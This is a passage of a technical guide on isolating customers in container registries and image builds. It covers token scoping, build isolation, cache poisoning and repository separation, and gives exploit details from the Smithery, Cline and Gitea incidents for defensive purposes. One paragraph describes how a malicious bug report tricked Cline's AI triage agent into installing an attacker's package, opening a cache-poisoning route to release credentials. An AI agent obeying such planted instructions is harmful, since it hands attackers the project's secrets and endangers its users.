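| Google Artifact Registry | One Google repository, which can hold many images | 60 minutes | Project-wide roles; service account keys |
| Azure Container Registry | One repository or a name prefix, after a change of mode | 3 hours | Registry-wide mode; acceptance of general Azure tokens; the administrator account, if someone has enabled it |
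| Harbor | One project, which groups repositories | Set by the operator | Initial administrator password; public projects; robot accounts that never expire |

Amazon's login token is much broader than the one in Docker's protocol. It has the same permissions as the identity that fetched it and works on every ECR registry that identity can use, according to AWS's *Private registry authentication in Amazon ECR*. If the provider's control software fetches a token and passes it to Harrow's build, the build can write wherever the control software can, for up to 12 hours. The provider has to narrow the identity's permissions before fetching the token. It can give each customer's builds their own role, or use a shared role with a temporary policy that permits only one repository.

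A repository in Google's Artifact Registry can contain many different images, so if a provider puts all 400 customers' images in one, a role on that repository covers all of them. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* recommends granting roles on individual repositories when accounts need different levels of access. It also describes an exception for virtual repositories, which offer several others through a single address. A role on a virtual repository applies to all the repositories behind it, whatever their own permissions are. If a provider adds a private repository to a virtual one that customers can read, those customers can read the private one too.

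In Azure's original permission system, a role that allows pulling from a registry allows it from every repository there. A newer mode lets the operator attach a condition to a role, for example that the repository's name must start with `customers/harrow/`. Microsoft's *Azure Container Registry Repository Permissions with Attribute-based Access Control (ABAC)* (2026) recommends this mode for platforms with many tenants, but a registry doesn't use it unless the operator turns it on.

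The change immediately disables the older roles AcrPull, AcrPush and AcrDelete. Owner, Contributor and Reader keep their management rights but can no longer push, pull or delete images, and the registry's automated build tasks lose their default access. An operator who changes the mode of a live registry without preparing new roles will probably interrupt builds and deployments. If Azure can't evaluate a condition, it denies access, so such an error causes an outage rather than exposing images. The role for listing repositories can't be limited to part of the registry, so if repository paths contain customers' names, anyone with that role can see who the customers are.

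Azure also offers tokens outside its main identity system. Each token allows certain actions on chosen repositories, and the operator can disable it at any time or give its password an expiry date. Because the expiry date is optional, the inventory should include it. Azure registries also accept, by default, login tokens meant for managing Azure resources in general. The operator can set a registry to accept only tokens issued for container registries, so that a general token stolen elsewhere can't open it.

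Harbor assigns roles by project, so a provider that wants to separate its customers needs a project for each. Automated systems log in with robot accounts, which an operator can limit to a single project or extend to all of them. A robot account that covers all projects recreates the shared push key from the example.

### Image pulls with each workload's own identity

The nodes' credential is harder to narrow than the build workers' credential. A node runs whatever the cluster assigns to it, so a node-wide credential has to be able to pull every image the node might need. *KEP-4412* (2024), a Kubernetes design proposal, notes that any workload on the node can then use any of those images. The established alternative is to store a separate secret for each workload, but these secrets are long-lived and hard to replace.

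The proposal lets each workload pull with its own identity. In Kubernetes, a workload runs under a service account, and the cluster can issue a short-lived signed token that proves which account it is. Suppose Harrow's translator runs under a service account in Harrow's own namespace. When a node needs the translator's image, the pull proceeds as Kubernetes (2025) describes:

1. The node's Kubernetes agent, the kubelet, looks for a registry credential that it has already obtained for this account.
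2. If there is none, it requests a token for Harrow's service account from the cluster.
3. It passes the token to a credential plug-in on the node.
4. The plug-in exchanges the token for a registry credential.
5. The kubelet pulls the image and records which service account it used.

Nobody has to store a registry password in the cluster, and the registry can limit Harrow's account to Harrow's repository. The record in the last step also matters for private images that remain on the node.

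This separates customers' registry access only if they have different service accounts. In one of the two caching modes, the kubelet reuses a registry credential for every workload with the same service account. If a provider runs all its customers under one account, they all have the same access as before. The other mode ties a cached credential to an individual token, and a plug-in can turn caching off altogether, though every pull then requires a new exchange.

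A second setting controls where the tokens are valid. Each token names an audience, the system that should accept it. The cluster's permissions list the audiences for which nodes may request tokens, and an operator can further restrict these requests to particular service accounts. The configuration also accepts a wildcard for any audience, which could let someone who takes over a node request tokens for systems unrelated to images.

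Taking over a node is still serious. The kubelet must be able to obtain credentials for the workloads it runs, so an attacker who controls it could pull those customers' images. But the attacker can no longer get a credential for all 400 repositories from any single node.

In its list of feature switches, Kubernetes has marked the feature as beta and on by default since version 1.34, and that was still its status in December 2026. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 features that became stable in the August 2026 release, and this is not one of them. With the feature on, the kubelet supports the exchange, but it sends no service account tokens until the operator configures the plug-in to receive them. The plug-in must also know how to exchange them.

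Plug-ins differ in which identity they use. JFrog, which sells the Artifactory registry, offers one that can exchange either the node's identity or, on Amazon's cloud, the workload's identity for a short-lived registry token. Both options remove the stored password. With the node's identity, however, all workloads on the node still have the same rights, so an operator who wants to separate customers should check which identity the plug-in uses.

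### How narrow permissions fail

#### Registries that trust the internal network

If a registry doesn't require authentication, every other restriction is irrelevant. Operators sometimes leave a registry open because only internal machines can connect to it, but on a platform that runs customers' code, that code is already running on an internal machine. After the Hugging Face case, Wiz advised requiring authentication even on internal registries.

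None of the 8,817 registries that TrendAI found exposed on the public internet required authentication, and 6,259 (71%) seemed to accept pushes. TrendAI inferred this from how the registries responded to different types of HTTP request, without uploading anything. An independent researcher whom TrendAI cites did upload harmless images, and 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%) accepted them, which makes TrendAI's indirect method more believable.

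The researchers examined 3,579 registries in detail and extracted 1,453 different AI models. They counted 480 AI-related images, compared with none in their 2023 study. Part of the increase may come from the wider search, because the earlier study covered only registries hosted with cloud providers. A scan from the internet also misses registries that are open only inside a provider's network, which matter most here, and nobody has published a comparable count of them.

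#### Rules that match too much

Rules based on names fail in small ways that are easy to miss. Microsoft warns that a prefix in an Azure condition must end with a slash. If the provider grants Harrow access to names starting with `customers/harrow`, the rule covers Harrow's repositories but also these:

```
customers/harrow-test/api
customers/harrowgate/chatbot
```

If customers choose their own account names, an attacker can exploit the missing slash by registering as `har`. They would then get access to everything that starts with `customers/har`, including Harrow's translator. Providers can avoid this by ending the prefix with a slash and using fixed-length random identifiers in place of customers' names.

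Omitting the condition is worse than getting it wrong, because in Azure's newer mode a role without a condition applies to the whole registry. The role's name is the same either way, so a reviewer who reads only a list of role names can't tell a credential that reaches one customer from one that reaches 400. Project-wide roles at Google raise the same problem, since they also cover repositories created later.

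#### Administrator accounts

An administrator account bypasses the finer rules, and several people and programs often share its password. Azure creates one for every registry but leaves it disabled, according to Microsoft. An operator can keep it disabled with built-in policies. Microsoft lists one that blocks registries with the account enabled and one that turns the account off. A third only reports registries where the account is enabled.

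Moving to repository-level permissions may not close the route Mahon used from the Contributor role. Enabling the administrator account and reading its passwords required permission to change the registry's settings and list its credentials. These are management rights, which Contributor keeps in the newer mode. An operator should therefore block the administrator account by policy and reduce the number of Contributors. Mahon recommends assigning broad roles rarely, limiting them to particular container resources and making them expire after a set time.

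#### Secrets that outlast their purpose

Google's service account keys are long-lived. Google Cloud's *Authenticate Docker to Artifact Registry* describes access tokens, which expire after 60 minutes, as safer. If a key is unavoidable, Google Cloud's *Configure authentication to Artifact Registry for npm* advises using a dedicated service account whose role has only the permissions it needs.

Short token lifetimes help less while an attacker is still inside, because an attacker who can run code beside a credential source can request a new token whenever the old one expires. Expiry matters once the provider has removed the attacker. If the attacker copied a fresh token just before being removed at 09:30, then at the lifetimes in the table above, the token would work until about 10:30 at Google, 12:30 at Azure and 21:30 at Amazon, unless the provider cancelled it or removed the rights behind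 it. The token's scope determines how many customers are at risk during those hours, so an operator with time for only one change should narrow the scope.

#### Brokers that serve many customers

Short-lived credentials can come from a credential broker, a program with wide rights that issues narrower credentials to others. The token server in Docker's protocol is a broker, and so is any service that a node's plug-in contacts to exchange tokens. A provider that installs a broker removes keys from hundreds of machines but concentrates the keys' power in one program. If the broker can issue a push token for any repository in the example, its reach is 400.

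The usual danger is that the broker gives a valid credential to the wrong customer. The broker has to identify the customer using evidence that the customer can't alter. The field `customer=harrow` in a request doesn't prove who sent it, because any customer can type that field. A token signed by the cluster is better evidence, if the broker checks its signature, audience and service account.

A Kubernetes service account can carry annotations, which are free-form metadata, and the kubelet can pass chosen annotations to the plug-in along with the token. Azure and Google use annotations to link a service account to a cloud identity. According to the proposal, no existing integration bases a security decision on them. If a provider wrote a plug-in that took the customer's name from an annotation, any customer who could edit their own service account could change the name to `harrow` and receive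 Harrow's images.

A broker should also be unreachable from places that have no need for it. SAP's Helm server was in effect an unguarded broker.

### Testing the boundary with repositories made for the purpose

A test has to show that the registry refuses a push across the boundary, without risking a customer's image if it accepts. The operator can create two customer accounts through the normal sign-up process and give each a repository that no workload uses:

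```
registry.example/customers/test-a/probe
registry.example/customers/test-b/probe
registry.example/platform/probe
```

The third address is a test repository among the platform images, with no users either. The tester then starts an ordinary container and an ordinary build as test-a, collects whatever credentials are available in each place, and tries the following with every one of them:

| Attempt | Expected result |
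|---|---|
| Contact the registry without credentials | 401 and a challenge |
| Request a token for test-b's repository without credentials | Refusal, or a token with an empty list |
| Pull from test-a's repository | Success |
| Push a new tag to test-a's repository | Success for the build credential, refusal for the node's |
| Pull from test-b's repository | Refusal |
| Push a new tag to test-b's repository | Refusal |
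| Push a new tag to the platform test repository | Refusal |
| List all repositories | Refusal |

The test image should be tiny and harmless, with a tag that has never been used, so that it overwrites nothing if the push unexpectedly succeeds. The tester records the time of each attempt, to check whether it appears in the registry's logs, and deletes the image afterwards.

The second row is needed because a challenge alone does not prove that a registry is closed. Docker's protocol allows a token server to accept anonymous clients, which is how public images work. A misconfigured token server could issue a push token to a caller with no credentials, right after the registry refused that caller with a 401.

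The test needs the permitted push as well as the forbidden ones. If both kinds fail, the cause may be a broken network connection or a faulty image, so the failure at test-b's repository doesn't show that permissions blocked the push. The error message helps distinguish a permission refusal from these other faults. In a worked example from peryx, a registry server, a client with a valid credential pushes to a repository outside its scope. The server returns a 401 with the code `insufficient_scope`, and Docker reports "denied: token does not grant this action". A timeout or an image-format error would not count as a pass.

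Test repositories reveal faults in general rules, but not a special grant that someone once made on a real customer's repository. Where the registry uses Docker's protocol, the operator can look for such grants without touching any images. For each credential, a script asks the token server for pull and push rights on each of the 412 repositories and reads the `access` list in the replies. Any unexpected repository in the list is a fault. The test pushes are still needed, because this check covers only the token server's decisions. A registry with a flaw like the one in Quay could accept a push that its token server never authorised.

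A customer who wants to judge a provider from outside can get the provider's written permission and then run the smaller version with two accounts of their own. The provider should repeat the full set after every change to roles, prefixes or plug-ins, and whenever it adds a place where customers' code runs.

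## Building customers' images without exposing push access

The build workers' key was the most urgent entry in the example inventory. Besides narrowing that key, the provider can change how builds work so that hostile code can access only a credential for its own customer's repository, or none.

### Customer code on the build machine

According to Docker's Dockerfile reference, `RUN` executes a command during the build and saves the result in the image, while `CMD` only sets the command to run when the container starts. A provider that has locked down its customers' running containers has therefore restricted `CMD` commands, but may not have restricted `RUN` commands, which execute in the build environment. At Hugging Face Spaces, Wiz reached the shared registry by moving its program from `CMD` to `RUN`.

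Builds often have looser restrictions because they have to download packages, and build steps have network access by default. A Dockerfile can turn this off for a step with `RUN --network=none`, but the customer writes the Dockerfile, and a hostile customer will leave the option out. The provider therefore has to enforce network limits from outside the build. Build steps need to reach package sources, but not the metadata service or the cluster's internal tools.

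Other options loosen the restrictions. `--network=host` puts a step on the machine's own network, and `--security=insecure` runs it without a sandbox. BuildKit, Docker's build engine, allows these options only if the operator has enabled them, so a provider that builds images for untrusted customers should leave both off.

A Dockerfile can choose the program that interprets it, called a frontend, by naming an image in a `#syntax` line. An advisory by 1SEAL (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-33747, that let a malicious frontend escape the directory BuildKit should have confined it to. The public advisory rates the flaw high severity, and 1SEAL considers it potentially critical where many customers share a build service with access to the host's files. Docker's standard frontend isn't affected, so providers can reduce this risk by rejecting all others.

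### Three ways to push the finished image

| Design | What hostile build code can gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key on the build worker | Write access to all 400 customer repositories | Almost none |
| Short-lived token for one repository | Write access to that customer's repository until the token expires | A credential broker and one request per build |
| Separate push program, with no credential on the worker | No push access, only control over the contents of its own image | Slower builds and another program to protect |

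When customers' builds share a key, hostile code in one build may not find it immediately, because build tools can keep the key outside the containers where build steps run. The security of the other 399 customers then depends on that container boundary and on every program outside it that handles customers' files.

The control software obtains a token that works only for the repository `customers/harrow/translator` and gives it to the worker that builds Harrow's image. If one of Harrow's packages is malicious, its install script could steal the token. The script can already put anything into the image being built, but the token would also let it overwrite older versions that Harrow keeps for emergencies, or push images that skip the provider's scans.

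A large image can take longer to build than a push token lasts. The provider can issue the token after the last build step has finished and the worker has killed any processes the steps left running, rather than extend the token's lifetime. Each worker should handle only one build, or code left behind by one customer could read the next customer's token. The worker must not hold an identity that can request tokens for other repositories.

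Cloud Native Buildpacks, an open-source system that turns source code into images without a Dockerfile, shows how to keep credentials off the worker. The project's *What is the lifecycle?* divides a build into five phases. Three examine the previous image, restore cached layers and export the new image, and need access to the registry or to a local Docker service. The other two identify the type of application and build it, and they run in separate containers. CNCF TAG Security's *Cloud Native Buildpacks Security Assessment* states the underlying rule that registry credentials must not be present in containers that run application code or build tools.

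A provider could apply the same rule to Harrow's Dockerfile:

1. The control software starts a fresh machine with Harrow's files and no registry credential.
2. The machine runs the build steps and writes the finished image to an archive.
3. The control software shuts the build down and passes the archive to a push program on another machine.
4. The push program checks the archive's format and calculates the digests itself, without running anything in the image.
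5. It pushes the image to the repository that the control software recorded for this build, ignoring any name inside the archive.

The last step closes a route that Kirov and Rolland (2024) found in Buildpacks and reported in *Cloud Native Buildpacks*, an audit by the security firm Quarkslab. They gave an application image the same name as an image that Buildpacks uses for its own trusted phases, and the next build on that machine ran their image instead. A malicious program inside that image could create a container with full privileges and access to the host's files.

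Separate containers make builds significantly slower, according to Kirov and Rolland, and copying a multi-gigabyte AI image to another machine adds to the delay. Buildpacks therefore has a faster mode that runs all five phases in one container if the operator trusts the builder (the packaged set of build tools). According to Cloud Native Buildpacks, its `pack` command by default trusts every builder it suggests.

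That trust covers the build tools but not the customer's source code, which may include install scripts. In the faster mode, those scripts run under a user account with few rights, in a container that also has registry access. Kirov and Rolland showed that a build process could regain administrator rights if the builder contained a badly configured program, and warned that in this mode the process could then take over the host. A provider that builds strangers' code should use separate containers even if it trusts the builder.

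Most of the gain comes from replacing the shared key with tokens for single repositories, so a provider short of time should do that first. If the push program requests a new token for each image, a customer who successfully attacks it with a malformed archive doesn't immediately get access to every repository.

### The token in Smithery's build directory

Smithery hosts MCP servers, programs that connect AI applications to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian obtained a credential from Smithery's build machine that gave them control of the hosted servers. They published the case that October.

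Customers submitted a GitHub repository containing their code, a Dockerfile and a settings file. One setting, `dockerBuildPath`, named the build context, the folder from which a build can copy files into the image. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the customer's repository. The researchers used these settings:

```
build:
  dockerfile: "test/Dockerfile"
  dockerBuildPath: ".."
```

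The two dots mean the parent folder, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. Docker removes any `..` that would take a copy instruction in a Dockerfile outside the build context, but that didn't help here because the setting moved the context itself.

For the attack to work, the build account had to be able to read everything in the chosen folder, which ruled out the root of the file system. The folder also had to contain the researchers' Dockerfile at a path they could predict. Their repository was called `test`, so they knew the path would be `test/Dockerfile`.

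Their first build copied the home directory into the image and sent them a list of its files. The list included `.docker/config.json`, where Docker can store registry logins. A second build sent them that file, which held a token for the registry of Fly.io, the cloud platform that ran Smithery's servers.

Fly.io used one type of token for both its registry and the interface that controls its machines, so a token's access to each depended only on the rights assigned to it. Smithery's token worked for both. The researchers used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. They also used it to run a command as administrator on one server. They recorded network traffic on a server and found an API key that a client had sent.

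GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have collected the credentials of thousands of customers in this way, but reports no evidence that anyone did. It told Smithery about the flaw on 13 June, three days after finding it. Smithery replaced the token and deployed a partial fix the next day, and completed the fix on 15 June.

The token already let an attacker run commands on the servers, so they wouldn't have needed to push an image, and GitGuardian doesn't describe pushing one. The reach formula in the previous section counts only repositories, so it would have underestimated this token's reach. An inventory should also record what each registry credential gives access to besides repositories.

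A separate push program would not necessarily have prevented the leak. Smithery's own build software fetched the files because a customer's setting pointed to them, and the researchers' code never broke out of its container. If the push program had kept its token in the same home directory, the token would still have leaked. The credential has to be on another machine, or at least somewhere the build software can't read. The build software should also work out the full path of the build context, following any links, and reject it if it lies outside the customer's files.

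### What SLSA Build Level 3 requires

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well a build process resists tampering. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the software was built. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs that record. At Level 3, according to SLSA's *Build*, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the secrets used to sign provenance away from customers' build steps.

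Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification sets out the isolation requirement in detail. It applies even between two builds of the same project:

- A build can't access any secrets of the build platform, such as its signing key.
- Builds that run at the same time can't affect one another, for example by altering another build's memory.
- A build can't affect the environment of a later one, so each build gets a fresh environment.
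- A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be the same with or without the cache.
- The platform doesn't open services that allow remote influence on a build, unless the provenance records those interactions.

The platform must keep its signing key in a secure system that only the build service's account can use. If a customer's build step could read the key, it could sign a false record for an altered image, and the signature would pass later checks.

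The requirements are less clear about push credentials. A shared push key is a platform secret, so on a plain reading, a build that can access it breaks the first rule. But the rule's stated purpose is to protect provenance, so an assessor might check only the signing key. It is even less clear whether the rule covers a token for the customer's own repository. Customers should therefore ask how a provider pushes images, because a claim to meet Level 3 doesn't show this.

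SLSA's sample questions can help assess a platform. They include how the platform stops builds from reading or overwriting another build's files in output storage, and how the control software processes settings supplied by users. SLSA gives "not at all" as a possible answer to the second question, which is roughly how Smithery handled its build path.

SLSA Level 3 doesn't require builds to run without network access, so customers' build steps on a compliant platform may still be able to connect to the internal registry. The registry therefore needs its own authentication. SLSA also warns that reaching Level 3 usually requires significant changes to an existing build platform. Providers may assess themselves, but SLSA says they should publish their evidence, which customers can check.

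### Cache poisoning

If every build starts in an empty environment, Harrow has to download and install the same packages each time it fixes a typing error. A build cache saves time by keeping layers from earlier builds. Harrow's Dockerfile might begin like this:

```
FROM registry.example/platform/python-gpu:3
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
```

Docker's *Build cache invalidation* explains how the builder decides whether to reuse a layer. The builder first checks for the base image, then compares each instruction with the cached layers. For `COPY`, it also calculates a checksum to see whether the files have changed. For most `RUN` instructions, it checks only that the text and the earlier steps match. If they do, it reuses the old layer, so an instruction that calls `pip` doesn't run again.

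In cache poisoning, one build leaves an altered layer that another build reuses. An attacker who knows Harrow's base image and package list can write a Dockerfile that matches the same cache entry as Harrow's. If the builder works correctly, this alone does no harm, because the attacker's build runs the same command and saves the same packages. The attacker also needs a way to write to the cache directly, or to change something that affects the result but that the builder doesn't check when matching cache entries, such as a package folder that several builds share.

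Nx, a company that makes build tools, gives two conditions for a safe shared cache: the cache key must cover every input that affects the result, and only trusted builds may write entries under that key. Signing the entries isn't enough, because a signature shows who produced a layer but not whether the key covered all of its inputs.

None of the three push designs stops cache poisoning. If Harrow's build reuses an altered layer from the cache, the resulting image will contain that layer even though Harrow's own files are clean, and the push program will still put the image in the right repository with a valid credential.

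Kirov and Rolland demonstrated the attack in Buildpacks, which at the time matched caches to applications by name alone. They built a Java application, then used a malicious build tool to build a different application under the same name. This let them read the first application's cached files and add an empty file to one of its layers. When they rebuilt the Java application, the finished image contained that file. An attacker could have added code instead. On a hosted service, the same fault could arise if two customers called their application `translator` and the provider left the customer's identity out of the cache name.

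The auditors proposed two remedies and recommended using both. The simpler one deletes the cache after any build that fails or uses untrusted tools, and lets only the administrator account read or write it. The other gives each application a secret key, which the build system uses to calculate an authentication code over the cache. Before the next build, the system recalculates the code and deletes the cache if it doesn't match. This detects another customer's changes, but not changes made by a malicious package during Harrow's own build, because the system calculates the code after the build finishes.

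Attackers appear to have used cache poisoning against Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline used an AI agent on GitHub to sort incoming bug reports, and a malicious report could trick the agent into installing a package that ran the attacker's code. Willison explains that the sorting job had no access to the secrets for publishing releases, but it shared a cache key with the nightly release job. GitHub removes cache entries once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could add 11 GB of junk to push out the genuine entry, then save a malicious one under the same key for the release job to load.

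On 17 February 2026, someone used a valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw, without users' consent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker reportedly obtained publication credentials through the bug-report agent and the cache. Cline deprecated the release and revoked the token that day, and described OpenClaw as non-malicious. The attack moved between two jobs in one company's project, but a provider would face the same danger if its platform images and its customers' images shared a cache.

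#### Separate caches and shared read-only caches

If each customer has a separate cache, a hostile build can poison only that customer's later builds. The provider should identify each cache by an account number that it assigns, because two customers can choose the same application name. The drawbacks are slow first builds and duplicate storage. If 400 customers each cache the same 3 GB of machine learning libraries, the copies take up 1.2 TB.

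A shared cache of common layers avoids the duplication. The provider builds the layers itself, and customers' builds can read them but not add or change any. The cache helps only with packages the provider has chosen in advance. Anyone who compromises the process that fills it can reach all 400 customers, so that process needs the same protection as the one that builds platform images. The provider shouldn't copy popular layers into the cache from customers' builds, because those layers may contain private files or altered code.

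Harrow's build combines the two by reading common layers from the shared cache and saving its own layers in a private one. GitHub has adopted a similar arrangement. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), some jobs that outsiders can trigger can still restore files from the main cache but can no longer save to it. Trusted jobs save to it instead, and pull requests keep write access because they use a separate part of the cache. GitHub made the change because attackers were poisoning shared entries to reach jobs with more privileges and better credentials.

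It is safest to build platform images without reading any cache, as Nx advises for software releases. The example provider has only 12 platform images, so it can probably accept the slower builds.

#### Cache folders inside a build step

BuildKit also offers cache mounts, which are folders that keep downloaded packages between builds without becoming part of the image. Notes by bastantoine repeat Docker's warning that another build may overwrite the files in these folders. A provider that separates cached layers by customer but shares these folders still leaves a route between customers.

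Cache mounts have also exposed files on the build machine. OSV's *BuildKit vulnerable to possible race condition with accessing subpaths from cache mounts* (2024) describes how two malicious build steps running in parallel with a shared cache mount could gain access to the host's files. BuildKit fixed this in version 0.12.5. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15788* describes a flaw on Windows build workers that let an untrusted user's build read host files through a cache mount. If the worker stores a shared push key on disk, either flaw could expose it. Running each build in a separate virtual machine with no push key on it would leave much less for an attacker to read.

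The operator can check for shared caches with the two test accounts from the previous section. Both accounts should build applications with the same name and the same opening instructions. The build for test-a writes a uniquely named, harmless file to every cache folder it can find. The operator then searches for that file during test-b's build and in the finished image. The operator should also repeat test-b's build with caching turned off and compare the files in the two images rather than their digests, since timestamps alone can change the digests.

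## Separating repositories by customer

A push token limited to Harrow's repository protects the provider's other customers only if their images are in other repositories. Providers can separate customers to four degrees:

| Arrangement | What enforces the boundary | What one access mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One repository, with a tag for each customer | The provider's own push and deployment software | All 400 customers |
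| A repository for each customer | The registry's permission rules | One customer, or all 400 if the mistake is in a general rule |
| A project or cloud account for each customer | Project membership, or the cloud company's boundary between accounts | One customer, unless the identity involved has rights in many projects or accounts |
| A registry server for each customer | Separate programs, logins and storage | One customer, unless the servers share an administrator password or a token server |

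### One repository with a tag for each customer

If customers share one repository, Harrow's image might have the address `registry.example/customers/all:harrow-v1`, and the image of another customer, Tarn, might have `registry.example/customers/all:tarn-v1`. Registries usually grant push rights on whole repositories, so a build that can push Harrow's tag can also point Tarn's tag at a different image. The provider can prevent this by giving the only push credential to a separate program that chooses the tag itself. But pull rights still cover the whole repository, so any credential that can pull Harrow's image can pull every other customer's.

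Customers who share a repository also share its image limit. AWS's *Amazon ECR service quotas* gives a default limit of 100,000 images per repository, which AWS can raise on request. For 400 customers, that is 250 images each. If one customer's automated build pushed a new image every five minutes and nobody deleted the old ones, it would reach the limit in less than a year and block everyone else's pushes. Sharing a repository is adequate for one company's own software but a poor choice for images from customers who don't trust one another.

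### A repository for each customer

Here the registry compares the repository named in each request with the caller's permissions. A mistake in Harrow's own rule exposes Harrow, but the provider can expose many customers through a mistake in a template it applies to all of them, such as leaving the final slash off a prefix.

Amazon's limits leave plenty of room for this design. In November 2024, the default limit rose from 10,000 to 100,000 repositories per account in each region, according to AWS's *Amazon ECR announces 10x increase in repository limit to 100,000* (2024), and customers can request more. A provider that creates a repository for each application, rather than each customer, will reach the limit sooner. It should cap how many each customer can create, or one customer could use up the limit and prevent new customers from signing up. AWS's *Amazon ECR now supports additional metrics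 for monitoring repositories* (2026) describes counters for repositories and for images per repository that can trigger an alert before either limit is reached.

### A project or cloud account for each customer

Every AWS account comes with its own registry, and the account number is part of the registry's address, as the training site Tutorials Dojo explains. Harrow's and Tarn's images might be at these addresses:

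```
111122223333.dkr.ecr.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com/translator
444455556666.dkr.ecr.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com/chatbot
```

A rule in Harrow's account that matches too many repository names still can't match Tarn's, because Tarn's repository is in another account. An identity from one account can use another account's repositories only if that account permits it. The remaining danger is the provider's control software, which has to create repositories and deploy images in all 400 accounts. If the software has administrator rights in every account, anyone who takes it over can reach every customer.

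The word "project" means boundaries of different strengths in Google Cloud and Harbor. A Google Cloud project is comparable to a separate account, although a role granted on an organisation applies to every project in it. A Harbor project is a group of repositories on a shared server, so a flaw in Harbor's access checks could let one customer into another's project.

When each customer has a separate account, each gets a full allowance of repositories. The provider is then limited by how many accounts or projects the cloud company allows, and should settle that number before committing to the design.

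### A registry server for each customer

Separate registry servers isolate customers most strongly, provided that each server has its own administrators, storage and token-signing keys. If all 400 servers accept tokens from one token server, a fault in that token server can still expose every registry.

The provider also has 400 servers to update. Separate servers help less against a flaw that requires no login than against a stolen credential, because an attacker can exploit the flaw on every server they can connect to. For most providers, a repository per customer is a reasonable default. Separate accounts make sense for customers whose model weights or data are especially valuable, and separate servers for the few who will pay for them.

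### What separation costs in storage

AI images are large, and most of their content is often the same for every customer. Suppose each of the 400 customers has an image with 8 GB of common layers, such as Python, graphics libraries and a machine learning framework, and 1 GB of their own files:

```
Common layers stored once:           8 GB + 400 × 1 GB   =   408 GB
Common layers stored per customer:   400 × (8 GB + 1 GB) = 3,600 GB
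```

The difference is 3,192 GB. At an assumed price of $0.10 per gigabyte a month, it costs about $319 a month, or 80 cents per customer. Saving that amount is a weak reason to put customers who distrust one another in the same repository.

A new base image widens the gap. If all its layers change and every customer rebuilds, the registry needs another 8 GB with shared storage and another 3,200 GB without it. New versions of customers' own files don't widen the gap, because each repository keeps one copy of the common layers however many versions use them.

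### Sharing layers without sharing access

A provider can often give each customer a separate repository and still store the common layers once. The safest method is to remove duplicates after the upload. *Package Registry* says that Forgejo, an open-source service for hosting code and packages, keeps a single copy when two customers upload identical files. The second customer has already sent the complete file, so sharing the stored copy gives them no new data.

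The other method avoids the upload as well. The Open Container Initiative's distribution specification lets a client ask the registry to attach an existing layer to another repository, an operation called a cross-repository mount. When Harrow's translator starts from the provider's base image, the request might be:

```
POST /v2/customers/harrow/translator/blobs/uploads/
     ?mount=sha256:1c4e...&from=platform/python-gpu
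```

The registry has to check that the caller may push to `customers/harrow/translator` and pull from `platform/python-gpu`. If it omits the pull check, Tarn can steal Harrow's model weights without access to Harrow's repository. Tarn mounts the layer that holds the weights into its own repository, pushes a manifest that lists the layer, and pulls the image.

Tarn would need the layer's digest for this, but digests are hard to keep secret because they appear in manifests and build logs, which aren't designed to hide them.

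The specification lets a registry accept a mount request that names no source repository and look for the layer itself. On a shared registry, that search must cover only repositories the caller may read. The same limit applies when a client checks, before an upload, whether the registry already has a layer. If the registry searches its whole store and then accepts a manifest that refers to the layer, the client has obtained the layer without uploading it.

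An operator can test the separation between customers with two accounts, test-a and test-b. First, test-a pushes a layer of random data. Then test-b requests a mount of that layer twice, once naming test-a's repository as the source and once without naming a source. The registry may refuse or start an ordinary upload, but it must not attach the layer. Finally, test-b pushes a manifest that lists the layer's digest. The registry should reject the manifest because test-b never uploaded the data.

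Shared storage also complicates deletion. In Forgejo, deleting a package removes only the references to its files. A clean-up job deletes the files after they have gone unreferenced for a period that the operator sets. A provider that promises to erase a departing customer's data within a fixed time has to allow for that period in its deadline.

### A separate registry for platform images

As the reach example showed, a key for a single platform repository can affect all 400 customers, however carefully the provider has divided the customer repositories. If platform images are kept in the same registry, the most valuable targets share permission rules, an administrator account and software with the images that customers' builds push every day. A role granted without a condition, or a flaw like the one in Quay, would expose both the platform and customer repositories.

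The provider should put platform images in a second registry, with its own administrators and preferably in its own cloud account. Only the pipeline that builds platform images can write to it. Customer-facing identities, including the build workers, the nodes and the control software that handles customers' requests, can only pull the images they need. An attacker who gains full control of the customer registry still can't replace the base image.

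The provider shouldn't let customers read every image in the platform registry, because attackers can study internal images for flaws, as researchers did at Azure. Customers' builds need the base images but not the provider's internal components, so the provider should let only the machines that run those components pull their images.

Cross-repository mounts work only within one registry, so the customer registry needs its own copy of the common layers. This raises the total in the storage example from 408 to 416 GB. The provider can keep the copy in a repository that customers' builds can read but not write, and use it only as a source for mounts. Builds should still fetch the base image from the platform registry. Mounts identify layers by digest, so overwriting a tag in the copy can't change what a build mounts.

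### When the registry's own access checks fail: Gitea

All these arrangements except separate servers depend on the registry applying its rules correctly, and operators can also misunderstand the rules. A case involving Gitea, the code-hosting software from which Forgejo descends, seems to include both problems.

In April 2026, an automated testing agent from the security company NoScope found that anyone on the internet could pull private images from Gitea's container registry without an account. The fault affected the default configuration and had existed for nearly four years. NoScope's researchers confirmed it on their own Gitea server but have not published the details of the exploit.

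To estimate how many servers had the fault, NoScope used Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, which listed 34,144 Gitea servers. NoScope probed 100 of them, and 93 responded as an affected server would, which suggests about 31,750 in total. The search missed servers with custom branding and those running other versions of the software, such as Forgejo, which NoScope also found to be affected. This is an estimate of servers at risk rather than exposed images, because the probe stopped before any private content and a server can have the fault without storing a private image.

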